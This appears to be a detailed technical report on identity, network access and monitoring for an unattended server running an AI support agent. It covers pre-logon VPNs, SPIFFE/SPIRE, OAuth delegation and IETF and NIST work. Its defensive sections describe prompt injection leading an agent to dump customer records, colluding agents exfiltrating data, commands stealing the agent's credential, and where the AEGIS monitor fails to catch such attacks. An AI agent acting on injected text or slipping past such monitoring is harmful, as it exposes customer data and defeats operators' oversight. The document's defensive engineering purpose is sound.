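An expired certificate causes a similar deadlock, because the host can't join the network to renew it. The same happens if the clock's battery dies and the date jumps back ten years. The host rejects the authentication server's certificate as not yet valid, so it can't reach a time server to correct the date. The restricted segment should therefore also provide access to a time server and a way to enrol again.

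Wired 802.1X checks a device when it connects, not every message it sends later. An attacker in the building could put a small device between the ticket host and its network jack, let the host authenticate, and then send traffic through the open port. MACsec, a related standard, prevents this if the host and the switch both support it, by authenticating and usually encrypting the traffic between them.

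### The pre-logon tunnel

The branch office network can now carry the host's traffic, but the company's internal services are elsewhere. A virtual private network (VPN) connects the host to them through an encrypted tunnel that ends at a gateway. Ordinary VPN programs connect only after a user logs in, but a pre-logon tunnel opens earlier by authenticating with the machine's own certificate.

Palo Alto Networks' *Remote Access VPN with Pre-Logon* and the same company's *Configure Pre-Logon Support for Prisma Access Agent* describe the process for two of its products. In outline, it works like this:

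1. IT staff install a machine certificate before handing over the computer.
2. When the computer starts or wakes, the VPN program presents that certificate.
3. The gateway checks that an authority the company trusts issued the certificate, then opens the tunnel.
4. No person has logged in yet, so the firewall files the traffic under a generic user called "pre-logon".
5. The firewall applies the rules for that user. Palo Alto Networks recommends one rule that allows only basic services, such as name lookup, parts of the company directory and system updates, and another that denies everything else.
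6. When a person logs in and authenticates, the firewall assigns the tunnel to that person and applies their rules, which are usually broader. On Windows the existing tunnel gets a new name, while on a Mac the VPN program closes it and builds another.
7. When the person logs out, the computer returns to the pre-logon tunnel.

Administrators can choose how the handover happens. Palo Alto Networks' *Set Up Pre-Logon for Prisma Access Agent* lists a persistent tunnel as the default, which keeps the first tunnel until the user successfully authenticates. A timed option instead keeps it for up to 180 minutes after login. The timed option defaults to 5 minutes, and a setting of 0 ends the tunnel immediately.

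The tunnel is designed for machines that a user will eventually log in to. Until then, it lets a laptop download patches, contact the company directory so a new employee can log in for the first time, and get help from support staff. Microsoft's equivalent, the device tunnel, has the same purpose. Hicks (2020) says in *Always On VPN Device Tunnel Only Deployment Considerations* that using it alone is supported but has serious drawbacks, because Microsoft intended it as an optional addition to a user tunnel.

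On an agent host, a user may never log in. The persistent tunnel then lasts indefinitely, and rules written for a few minutes at the login screen become the machine's permanent policy. Functions that wait for a login never start. For example, Palo Alto Networks' remote shell doesn't work while the computer is at the login screen, so administrators would lose it on the unattended machines where they need it most. Check Point's *Pre-Login Tunnel Connection for Windows* lists similar gaps in Check Point's own product, which doesn't check the device's security settings and can't force an upgrade of its own software when nobody is signed in.

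The agent's first query fails because its database isn't on the list of basic services. The quickest fix is to add the database to the pre-logon rules, but in Palo Alto Networks' newer product, every machine has the same user name before anyone logs in. A rule that matches only that name would open the database to every company laptop waiting at a login screen and to every program on the ticket host. The administrator needs a rule that also identifies the machine, or a separate gateway for agent hosts.

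### Tunnels for machines without users

Products with nearly identical names differ in whether they need a person. Check Point's pre-login tunnel shows a QR code on the Windows login screen, which the user scans with a phone to approve the connection. This suits an employee setting up a new laptop at home, but it can't work when no one is there to scan the code. Check Point's *Machine Certificate* explains that the company's older VPN supports tunnels that authenticate only the machine, provided the machine is listed in Active Directory, Microsoft's company directory.

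Axis Security's *Windows Pre-logon Tunnel* replaces the phone with a token that administrators place in the Windows registry, the system's central settings database. The token belongs to a special user account with its own access rule. This works unattended, but it again leaves a secret on the disk that can be copied. By default, the tunnel stops reopening once a user has signed in to the Axis program, so a technician who signs in once to fix a fault could leave the host unable to connect after its next restart.

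Pre-logon access also depends on the operating system. Palo Alto Networks offers pre-logon in its newer product only for Windows and Mac desktops. Microsoft supports its device tunnel only on domain-joined machines running the Enterprise or Education edition of Windows (*Configure VPN device tunnels in Windows client*). The device tunnel carries only traffic for listed company addresses. Other traffic goes straight to the internet, so strict rules on the tunnel don't stop an agent from sending data elsewhere.

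For Linux servers, the network security company AppGate sells a client without a graphical interface, which it recommends for virtual machines that run AI agents. O'Connor (2026) argues in *Secure Sandboxes for AI Innovation* that such machines often look isolated but still have broad network permissions and shared credentials. The article is marketing and includes no test results, but the crude version of the ticket host does have the weakness it describes.

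Mesh networks are another option. In a product such as Tailscale, each machine has its own key pair and connects directly to the others, while a central service distributes public keys and access rules. An administrator can give a server a tag, such as "ticket-agent", in place of a human owner, and write rules for that tag. This fits an agent host better than a shared pre-logon user because the tag can cover one machine. However, Tailscale turns off key expiry for tagged machines by default because nobody is there to log in again. A forgotten server can therefore keep its access for years.

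| Client | What opens the tunnel | Needs a person each time? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks pre-logon | Machine certificate | No | Newer product covers Windows and Mac desktops only |
| Microsoft device tunnel | Machine certificate | No | Domain-joined Windows, certain editions |
| Check Point pre-login tunnel | Approval on a phone | Yes | Windows only |
| Check Point machine certificate | Machine certificate | No | Machine must be in Active Directory |
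| Axis pre-logon tunnel | Token in the registry | No | Domain-joined Windows |
| Tagged mesh node | Machine's own key | No | Key may never expire |

### The ticket host's rules

The ticket host needs much less network access than a laptop at a login screen. *Device Tunnel Use Cases* (Hicks, 2020) lists domain controllers, the servers that check company logins, as required destinations for a Windows device tunnel. Update servers, certificate servers and management workstations are optional. A Linux host with no human users can do without domain controllers. This considerably reduces the risk to the network, because an attacker who takes over a domain controller can usually take over the whole Windows network.

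Until the agent program has identified itself, the tunnel allows four things:

| Destination | What the host may do | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Time server | Get the current time | Certificate checks fail if the date is wrong |
| Certificate authority and its checking server | Send boot evidence and renew the machine certificate | The certificate lasts only 24 hours |
| Management server | Fetch settings and report faults | Administrators have no other way to repair the host |
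| Update server | Download patches | The host must be able to fix a flaw before the agent runs |
| Anything else | Nothing | |

The table omits name lookup, although Hicks and Palo Alto Networks both list it, because a program can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up. The host has so few destinations that it can keep their addresses in a local file instead. The table also omits the Tang servers because the host contacts them inside the office before the tunnel exists.

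All four connections start from the host. The management server can't connect to the host, so it must wait for the host to check in, perhaps every five minutes. This slows urgent repairs but leaves no open port for an attacker to try. Windows owners once had little choice about this because any traffic filter on the device tunnel also blocked incoming management connections. According to Hicks, in *Always On VPN and Zero Trust Network Access (ZTNA)*, Windows 10 version 2004 added filters for incoming traffic.

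The remaining rules apply once the agent program has proved its identity with its own credential:

| Destination | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Vault | Fetch the secrets for this run |
| Support system | Read tickets |
| Database | Look up records |
| Code repository | Open pull requests |
| Model provider | Send text and receive the next step |

The gateway should attach these rules to a separate connection that the agent program opens, and leave the machine's tunnel unchanged. If it widened the machine's tunnel, as it does when a person logs in, every other program on the host would gain the same access. The separate connection can also close after each 6-minute run, so the host can reach customer data for only two hours a day. For the other 22 hours, it can reach only the time, certificate, management and update servers. The pre-logon products widen access only when a person logs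 in, so the owner would need a gateway that accepts program credentials.

### A thief with the hardware

A VPN that connects automatically will also connect for someone who steals the machine. In 2021, the security firm Dolos Group showed this in a test on a "stolen" company laptop that used BitLocker with the TPM alone. As *Understanding TPM Sniffing Attacks* recounts, the testers read the disk key as it left the TPM, added a back door to a virtual copy of the laptop and let its VPN connect, which got them into the company's internal network. They estimated that a prepared attacker could carry out the whole attack in less than 30 minutes, without soldering.

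A reader commenting on Schneier's *Defeating Microsoft's Trusted Platform Module* (2021) argued that this last step must have depended on a pre-logon tunnel, because a VPN that waited for the user to log in would not have connected. If so, the test is direct evidence against giving such tunnels broad access.

Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) reports that attackers can still read keys this way on most workstations, though not where the TPM is part of the main processor. In May 2026, a researcher disclosed YellowKey, another way around BitLocker that requires only the machine, a USB stick and Microsoft's own recovery tools (Eclypsium, 2026). It affected Windows Server 2025 as well as Windows 11. Microsoft has released patches, and NCSC Ireland's *Security Feature bypass in Windows OS(Multiple)* (2026) also recommends a startup PIN. But the ticket host can't enter a PIN by itself, and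 Eclypsium says the researcher is withholding a further attack that defeats PINs too.

A copied disk can be enough to connect to a company's network if the machine's private key isn't in the TPM. In SensePost's *From BitLocker-Suspended to Virtual Machine*, a tester copied a laptop's disk into a virtual machine and found that the copied certificates still worked for the company's Wi-Fi and VPN. The tester suspected that the laptop wasn't using its TPM to store them. A thief with the original laptop could have connected even if it was.

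Narrow pre-logon rules limit what that thief can reach. Under the ticket host's rules, a stolen machine could get the time, patches, settings and a renewed certificate. The certificate is the most useful to the thief because it extends their access until the company revokes it. The management server must also never send passwords in the host's settings.

But narrow rules protect an agent host less than they protect a laptop. A laptop's broader access stays closed until its owner logs in, whereas the ticket host has to start its agent without a login. If a stolen host's disk still unlocks, the thief can switch the machine on and it will do everything it normally does unattended, including authenticating the agent. A thief who gains control of the running system can then use the agent's database access.

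The owner therefore has to tie the host to its location. The Tang servers are the main barrier, because the disk won't unlock outside the office. The gateway can also be set to accept the ticket host's certificate only from the branch office's internet address. An alarm on the first missed run would alert the company to a missing server in little more than an hour, since the agent's 20 daily runs are 72 minutes apart if evenly spaced. Neither the Tang servers nor the address check stops an intruder who works on the machine inside the office, so the server still needs a locked room.

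## How does the agent get an identity separate from its machine?

The company's gateway opens the route to customer data only after the agent program identifies itself. The machine certificate can't identify the agent, because the update service, the tunnel software and the fault reporter all share that certificate. If the database accepted it, a flaw in any of these programs could expose customer records, and the log would show only "ticket-host". If the company then revoked the certificate to stop the agent, the host would also stop receiving patches and lose its link to the management server.

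Many companies still rely on shared credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for naming programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. Companies used SPIFFE for ordinary server software long before AI agents. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is writing more general standards, in which a SPIFFE identifier is one kind of WIMSE identifier.

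SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs credentials, and a daemon (a background program) on each machine. SPIRE's own name for the daemon is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI. The ticket host's agent would get its identity like this:

1. The company chooses a trust domain, which is the name under which one authority issues identities. Here it is `company.example`, and the SPIRE server holds the signing keys.
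2. An administrator chooses an identifier for the agent, `spiffe://company.example/ticket-agent`, and registers the conditions that a program must meet to receive it.
3. After the 03:00 restart, the daemon proves to the server which machine it runs on. This is node attestation. SPIRE can use the host's TPM and local certificate for it, with the same kind of decryption challenge as at enrolment.
4. The server gives the daemon a certificate and the list of identities that it may hand out on that machine.
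5. The agent program starts and contacts the daemon through a local socket, a channel that only programs on the same machine can use. It presents no password or key.
6. The daemon learns from the operating system's kernel which process is calling. It looks up properties of that process, such as its user account and program file, and compares them with the registered conditions. This is workload attestation.
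7. If everything matches, the daemon gives the program a short-lived certificate or token that contains the identifier.
8. The daemon gets a replacement before the old credential expires.

Workload attestation solves the bootstrapping problem for programs because the kernel already identifies each process, so the agent doesn't need a first secret. According to Otsuka and colleagues, version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secret store, added direct support for SPIFFE credentials, which the agent can use to log in on its own.

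The administrator's entry for the ticket host could look like this:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://company.example/ticket-agent` | The name that appears in the credential |
| Parent | `spiffe://company.example/host/ticket-host` | Only the daemon on the ticket host may hand out the credential |
| User | `unix:user:ticketagent` | The process must run under this account |
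| Program file | `unix:path:/opt/ticket-agent/bin/agent` | The process must have started from this file |
| File hash | `unix:sha256:` and the hash | The file must be this exact version |
| Lifetime | 3,600 seconds | A credential lasts one hour |

A process must meet all three conditions on user, file and hash. The parent is a name that the administrator assigns to whichever machine holds the "ticket-host" certificate. SPIRE can also name the machine automatically, but that name contains the certificate's fingerprint. The ticket host renews its certificate every 8 hours, so an entry that uses the automatic name could stop working after the next restart.

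The hash condition has the same drawback as tying a disk key to exact boot measurements. Updating the agent program changes the hash, so somebody must register the new hash before the agent restarts, or it can't get a credential. Without the hash, an attacker who replaced the file at that path would pass the check. Like the boot measurements, the entry doesn't cover the agent's written instructions or the model it uses.

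### Certificates, tokens and renewal

A thief can't use a stolen SPIFFE certificate without its private key, but anyone who steals the older type of SPIFFE token can use it until it expires. The agent should therefore use the certificate wherever the other end supports mutual TLS.

Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. Many companies put a proxy in front of their services, and the proxy ends the agent's connection and opens a new one, so the service behind it sees the proxy's identity. For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues describe a newer kind of token that the agent uses with a private key. The agent signs a proof for each request, which passes through the proxy with the request. The proof needs a short lifetime and a named recipient, because otherwise someone who intercepted it could send it again.

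Renewal hardly affects a host that works in short bursts, because a 6-minute run will usually finish before a one-hour certificate needs replacing. But by default, SPIRE's daemon keeps certificates ready for all the programs registered on its machine, even those that aren't running, so an intruder with administrator rights could take the agent's certificate between runs. The gateway can limit the damage by accepting the agent only during its scheduled runs.

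### Commands that run as the same user

Ordinary server programs do most of their work themselves, but an agent constantly starts other programs. To check a proposed fix, the ticket host's agent might run the repository's tests, which use libraries written by strangers. On Linux, a new process normally runs under the same user account as the program that started it. If the registration entry listed only the user, the daemon couldn't distinguish the tests from the agent. A malicious library could then connect to the socket and receive a valid certificate in the agent's name.

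The conditions on file and hash stop the simplest version of this attack, but an attacker can often get around them. Many agents are written in Python or JavaScript, and for these the kernel reports the language's interpreter as the program file. The interpreter is the same for every script in that language. A hostile command could also start a second copy of the genuine agent program and give it different instructions. On many Linux systems, the command could read the private key from the agent's memory, because processes of the same user may inspect each other.

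Agents that start other agents raise a similar problem. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF's WIMSE group, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that launched them, so every request to a service appears to come from the launching agent. One participant asked how the agents could share a credential that requires a private key. If they all run as one user on the same machine, they can use or copy the same key.

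The owner can separate the commands from the agent in several ways:

| Where commands run | How SPIRE tells them from the agent | What a hostile command can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's user account | By program file only, with the gaps above | The agent's files and often its memory |
| A separate user account | By user | Files open to all users, the host's network connections and flaws in the kernel |
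| A separate container | By user and container image | Flaws in the kernel and any folders the owner shares with the container |
| A separate virtual machine | By machine | Any network access it has and flaws in the virtualisation software |

The easiest improvement is to run commands under a separate user account. The program that holds the credentials runs as `ticketagent`, and it starts commands as another user, perhaps `ticketcmd`, which has no registration entry. The kernel also stops `ticketcmd` from reading the agent's memory. But the agent needs a small helper with enough privilege to start processes as another user, and a flaw in that helper could let a command gain administrator rights.

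A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and network but shares the host's kernel. The owner can leave SPIRE's socket out of the container so that commands inside can't request a credential. This works only if the agent can't control the container software. An agent that is allowed to start any container through a standard Docker installation can usually start one with access to the host's whole disk.

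A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a kernel flaw inside it doesn't directly expose the host. It takes more memory and starts more slowly, but that matters little for a server that works two hours a day. The ticket host should run the repository's tests in a virtual machine with no network access and no credentials, and run its other commands under a separate user.

The language model should have no credentials either. Kasselman and colleagues made this precaution a rule in their IETF draft between March and July 2026. On the ticket host, the model can request a database lookup, but the agent program connects to the database and returns only the result.

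None of these barriers stops a redirected agent from misusing its own access. If text in a ticket causes the model to look up every customer, the genuine agent program sends the query with its genuine certificate. Otsuka and colleagues point out that every current mechanism authenticates the container of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but doesn't check the content, which they define as the model, its instructions and the purpose of its next action.

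### Checking what the agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) addresses this gap on supercomputers, where it is especially wide. A researcher who launches an agent there gives it all of their authority. If the researcher works on projects A, B and C, an agent meant for project A can read the files of all three. It can also send data out through its encrypted connection to the model provider, which the computing centre has to allow.

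The AEGIS system extends attestation to cover how a program behaves as well as what it is. Each agent gets a profile that sets which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much time and memory it may use, and how data may move between projects and agents. A person can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to one job in Slurm, the software that schedules work on many supercomputers.

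A monitor on each machine then records when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to the network or starts a program. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checked programs inside the kernel. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for cooperation between agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its file access, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

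The researchers built four attacks. Three hid instructions, one in shared data files, one in a temporary folder that different users' jobs share, and one in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents worked together to move data out. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median detection time was about half a second, because each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting window. By then, the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack.

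In simulated runs of the same attacks, simpler defences did worse:

| Defence | Attacks detected, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | 4 |
| Scanning network traffic for sensitive data | 2 |
| Auditing file access | 2 |
| Strict sandbox | 2 |
| Analysing each agent's behaviour separately | 0 |

AEGIS needed all of its specialised checks to reach that score. When Li and colleagues turned off any one of four checks, such as the limit on data volume or the check for cooperation, it missed one attack. With only a list of permitted file paths, it missed every attack. One of the four checks searches for known injection phrases and is off by default, so a default installation would have missed the compromised tool in these simulations.

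The performance overhead was low. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's capacity in the attack trials. The monitor slowed file reading by 28.3% in a stress test that only read files, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. AEGIS raised no false alarms across 42 harmless actions in six workflows.

These results show that the method can work, but not how often it would succeed against attackers who know about it. The researchers designed all the attacks themselves and used only one machine for the trials on real hardware. None of the 42 harmless actions raised a false alarm, but even if those actions were typical and independent of each other, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. An agent takes many more than 42 actions a day, so even a 1% rate could mean constant interruptions. AEGIS also depends on the kernel being uncompromised, and an attacker with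 full control of the machine could alter it.

The ticket host needs AEGIS less than a supercomputer does, because its agent has narrow accounts of its own and inherits nobody's authority. Its profile would also be short, since the agent has four main destinations and a few folders. With that profile, AEGIS would detect a command that contacted an unknown server, but it would probably miss an agent that pasted ten customer records into a pull request, because the agent is allowed to use both the database and the repository, and the amount of data is small. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as good as the profile. Even an attack that AEGIS detects can leak data first, and 519 bytes is enough for a password or several names and addresses.

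### The case for treating agents as programs

The SPIFFE entry treats the agent like any other program. Whether it should is one of the main disputes in this field and affects which rules and tools apply to the agent.

Kasselman and colleagues are the leading advocates of this view. They define an agent as a workload (a running program) that repeatedly exchanges information with a language model and with tools until the model or its own logic ends the task. Their draft arranges existing standards in layers, which they call the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS:

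| Layer | What it covers | On the ticket host |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | One stable name for the agent | Its SPIFFE identifier |
| Credentials | Proof that the agent controls that name | The one-hour certificate |
| Provisioning | Issuing and renewing credentials after checks on the agent and its surroundings | SPIRE, with the TPM and the process checks |
| Authentication | Proving the identity to other systems | Mutual TLS with the gateway and vault |
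| Authorisation | Deciding what the agent may do | Permission to read tickets and open pull requests |
| Monitoring and remediation | Recording actions and reducing access when risk rises | Logs under the agent's identifier |
| Policy | The rules for all the other layers | The company's settings for this agent |
| Compliance | Comparing the records with the rules | A regular audit |

*Assembly Required*, by Lombardo, makes the best case for this approach. Lombardo, who co-authored the draft and works at Amazon's cloud business, argues that the identity field has enough standards but has an "assembly gap". Engineers have spent about two decades building and testing ways to identify software, and new formats for agents would repeat old mistakes. Lombardo accepts that agents carry different risks, since they choose their actions while running and often cross between organisations. But those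 risks mostly concern what an agent is allowed to do, and an agent still needs a name and a credential first.

Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth (a standard for granting limited access) together in production. According to Lombardo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake now let customers' programs log in with short-lived credentials from the customer's identity system. If the ticket host's model provider offers this, the agent no longer needs the provider's long-lived key, one of the four secrets in the original configuration file.

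Critics object that an agent and a program are different things. One program can run many agents, and one agent can move between programs or run as several copies. At the July IETF meeting, one participant opposed adopting the draft at that stage because it conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether something with only an account name and a secret counts as one. In June, Yaron Sheffer complained that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and left the division of work between WIMSE and OAuth unclear, according to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

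*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) partly answers the objection by applying the AIMS layers to platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent gets its own identifier, which the platform never reassigns to another agent and vouches for with a signed statement. The agent therefore keeps its identity regardless of which process runs it. But SPIRE's process checks can't confirm such an identity, so services have to trust the platform to keep its agents apart.

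In the first version of the draft, from March, Kasselman and colleagues made attestation a separate layer and compared it to checking a person's identity before opening an account. In July, they made it part of provisioning and broadened it to any signals about the agent's condition, without requiring a particular method. A company could therefore follow the draft with strong hardware evidence or with much weaker checks. Authors from OpenAI and the identity company Okta joined between the two versions.

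The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it by 9 September, according to the IETF's record for Kasselman and colleagues' draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but it does not make the text a standard.

### The case for giving agents user accounts

Microsoft takes a different approach for agents that work alongside employees. Its directory service, Entra, can give an agent its own user account, so the agent can have a mailbox and a calendar, belong to groups and take part in Teams chats. The account has no password and belongs to one agent, which signs in through a separate identity similar to one a program would use.

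The best argument for giving an agent its own user account is that much business software works only with user accounts. A support system may assign tickets only to someone with an account, and a document store may share files only with users and groups. With its own account, the agent can use these systems without borrowing an employee's login, and the logs record its actions separately from the employee's. Administrators can also review and disable its access with the tools they already use for staff.

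User accounts are designed for people, which is a drawback when an agent uses one. A company may give every user access to the staff handbook, the internal directory and dozens of shared folders, and an agent in the same groups gets all of it. If the company requires a code from a phone, the agent is locked out unless it gets an exception. Colleagues may also trust messages from the agent's account as they would a person's. At the July IETF meeting, Yaroslav Rosomakho, a co-author of the IETF draft, said that treating agents as humans is a mistake the draft is meant to correct.

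Like the IETF draft, Microsoft's design gives the agent a program-like identity, to which it then attaches a user account. The account is mainly for access to software that requires one. The ticket host's agent needs no mailbox or chat, so it should have a user account only where the support system or code repository supports no other form of access, and that account should not belong to the general staff groups.

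### The case for a new kind of identity

Otsuka and colleagues argue that neither borrowed model is enough and that identity for agents needs a design from first principles. They compare agents with people in four respects:

| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the identity rests on | A body | Model, instructions and credentials, all of which can change |
| Persistence | Continuous | The model persists, but the agent's working context often resets |
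| Verification | Stable features such as fingerprints | No stable behaviour to check, since the same input can produce different actions |
| Legal standing | Has rights and duties | Has none and acts for a person or organisation |

Anyone with a copy of an agent's files can run a second agent with the same claim to be the original, and changing an agent's model does not change its name or certificate. Otsuka and colleagues therefore define an agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what its owner declares it to be and what others observe it doing. Under this definition, a certificate is only one piece of evidence, and the agent's behaviour can weaken or strengthen its claim to an identity.

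One proposal would put a hash of the model and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change would invalidate the identity. This would reveal a swapped model, which SPIRE can't detect on the ticket host. But the ticket host rents its model from a provider and can't compute the hash, so it would have to trust the provider to report changes. A malicious ticket could also mislead the agent without changing the hash.

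Lombardo objects that such proposals tend to reinvent token formats, credential renewal and even the basic idea of a program's identity. Much of *AI Identity*'s argument also concerns systems built for people, such as browser logins, which the IETF draft doesn't propose to use for identifying agents. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready to use for identification, and mainly complain that these standards don't decide what an agent may do.

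Agents' unpredictability is also a weaker argument for a new kind of identity than it seems, because a new format wouldn't make an agent's next action any easier to predict than a certificate does. Companies can't predict what employees will do from their badges either, and they manage that risk with permissions, supervision and records. Otsuka and colleagues are right, however, that a service that has verified an agent still has little information about what the agent will do. They criticised the first version of the IETF draft for leaving its security section empty. In the July version, that section mostly refers to the security advice in the standards the draft combines, so it still lacks an analysis of threats specific to agents.

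For a host with one agent and a fixed set of tasks, the IETF approach is the most practical today. It works with available software, and the company can log the model version and instructions without waiting for a new standard. A new approach is easier to justify when agents start other agents across several organisations because, according to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every service in that situation trace a request back to the person who first authorised it.

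### What NIST is asking

NIST entered the discussion on 5 February 2026 with a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments until 2 April. Several of their questions apply directly to the ticket host:

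- Should an agent's identity be fixed, or should it last only for one task?
- Should the identity be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations?
- How should a company issue, replace and revoke an agent's keys?
- How can an agent have least privilege if nobody can fully predict what it will need to do?
- How can logs record an agent's actions and intent in a form that nobody can secretly change?
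- What limits the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded?

The ticket host's set-up handles the first two with a fixed identifier that works on only one machine. That suits a dedicated server, but it would hinder a company that moves agents between machines or creates a new one for each task.

The paper leans towards reusing existing standards. Candidates include SPIFFE and SPIRE, OAuth, and SCIM (a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems). The proposed project covers agents inside companies and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are much harder to identify.

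The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme notice for a talk on 10 November by one of the paper's authors. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it now accepts feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) In a post based on the comments, NIST took a position close to Lombardo's. It said many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades and advised building on existing standards.

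NIST intends the project to produce a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory. The demonstration project was still "planned" as of the November notice, so companies deploying agents now have to choose their own settings. Least privilege is the hardest to set for the ticket host, because SPIRE can prove which program is requesting access to the customer database but can't determine how much of it that program should see.

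## How does the agent get permission when no user is there to approve?

The ticket host's agent can prove its name with its SPIFFE certificate, but the certificate carries no permissions. Either an administrator gives permissions to the agent's own account, as a company does for its payroll program, or a person lends the agent some of their own permissions and then logs off.

On the ticket host, customers file the tickets and no employee requests each task, so the agent works on its own authority. If an engineer named Dana instead asks the agent to open pull requests on her behalf overnight, it should never be able to do more than Dana can, and its access should end if she changes jobs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, points out that one agent can switch between acting on its own authority and acting on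 a user's behalf. Each request should therefore show which authority it uses. Otherwise, an auditor may blame Dana for work she never requested.

### What an access token contains

OAuth can handle both cases. The agent is the client, the program that requests access. An authorisation server determines what the client may do and issues access tokens, which the client presents to a service such as the code repository.

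In OAuth's usual method for borrowed permissions, Dana logs in to the authorisation server in a browser and approves a list of permissions. The server sends the agent a one-time code, and the agent authenticates itself and swaps the code for an access token. Dana's password never reaches the agent. This method requires someone at the browser, so a host that restarts unattended at 03:00 needs another one.

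Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short signed texts made up of labelled statements called claims. Under the July version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the main claims for a pull request would look like this:

| Claim | What it states | Agent's own authority | Dana's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | Whose authority the token carries | The agent | Dana |
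| `client_id` | Which program requested the token | The agent | The agent |
| `aud` (audience) | Which service should accept it | The code repository | The code repository |
| `scope` | What it permits | Opening pull requests in one repository | The same |
| `exp` (expiry) | When it stops working | 10 minutes after issue | 10 minutes after issue |

### Tokens for the agent's own work

The simplest route is the client credentials grant, in which the agent requests a token for itself. Programs traditionally authenticate for this grant with a client secret, but that is a stored password and would bring back the problem of the ticket host's configuration file. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication*, an IETF draft (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann et al., 2026), replaces the secret with a SPIFFE credential. The agent presents its SPIFFE certificate to the authorisation server over a mutual TLS connection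 and gives its SPIFFE identifier as its client name. The server checks that the certificate comes from the company's SPIFFE authority and contains the same identifier, and that an administrator has registered that identifier.

A program can also send a SPIFFE token, which in the draft's example lasts five minutes and names the authorisation server as its only audience. A thief could use it to get access tokens until it expired, but couldn't use it directly at the database.

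The draft allows the identifier in a client's published details to end in `/*`, which matches every identifier under that path. With `spiffe://company.example/*`, every program in the company could authenticate as the ticket host's agent, so the registration should contain the agent's exact identifier.

The JWT authorisation grant helps when another organisation runs the service. If an outside supplier runs the support system, its authorisation server may have no record of the company's programs. The agent can get a signed statement naming it as the subject from its own company's server, then exchange the statement for an access token at the supplier's server. The supplier must already trust the company's server. OAuth makes client authentication optional for this grant, so if the supplier skips it, anyone who steals the statement can exchange it for a token.

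### Tokens for someone who has gone home

Token exchange lets a client trade one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), the standard that defines it, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. For delegation, the agent sends Dana's token together with one of its own. The new token can then name Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor, in the `act` claim. If the agent sends only Dana's token, the new one names only Dana. This is impersonation, because the repository can't tell the agent from her.

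The authorisation server should authenticate the agent during the exchange, because otherwise anyone who steals Dana's token can exchange it for other tokens. Dana's token can also carry a `may_act` claim that lists who may act for her. The agent should request a separate token for each service, since a token covers every requested permission at every requested service. If the agent requests a single token with "read" and "write" for both the support system and the repository, it can read from and write to both, although it only needs to read from one and write to the other.

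Implementations differ in which field holds the user and which holds the agent. A demonstration in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`, the reverse of the standard. A repository designed to read Dana's identity from `sub` would get the agent's instead and could apply the wrong permissions. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the existing standards lack a consistent way to represent the acting agent across token types.

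Red Hat's demonstration usefully limits the agent to actions that both the user's permissions and the agent's own permissions allow. If Dana can open pull requests in five repositories and the company allows the agent into one of them, the agent working for Dana can use only that one.

Transaction tokens protect a request after it reaches a service. Many services consist of smaller ones that pass along the caller's access token, and a copy may end up in a log file or crash report. Under the IETF's draft, the receiving service can swap the access token for one that covers a single transaction. This token records the caller and the details of the request, and becomes invalid if someone changes them. For example, the support system could pass along a token that only permits reading ticket 4127. The agent never sees this token, so the company depends on the supplier to provide the protection.

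These tokens will all expire before Dana returns in the morning, but the authorisation server can also issue a refresh token when she gives her consent. The agent later uses it to get new access tokens without her. Many services let refresh tokens last for weeks or months, which makes them similar to the long-lived secrets in the ticket host's original file. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give an example in which the agent sends the refresh token over a connection that it authenticates with its certificate. If the server requires the certificate, a thief needs the agent's private key as well as the refresh token.

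Consent can also become outdated. Dana may have approved the agent in March, when it had one tool, and by September it may have five tools and a different model. The refresh token still works, although she might not approve the agent as it is now.

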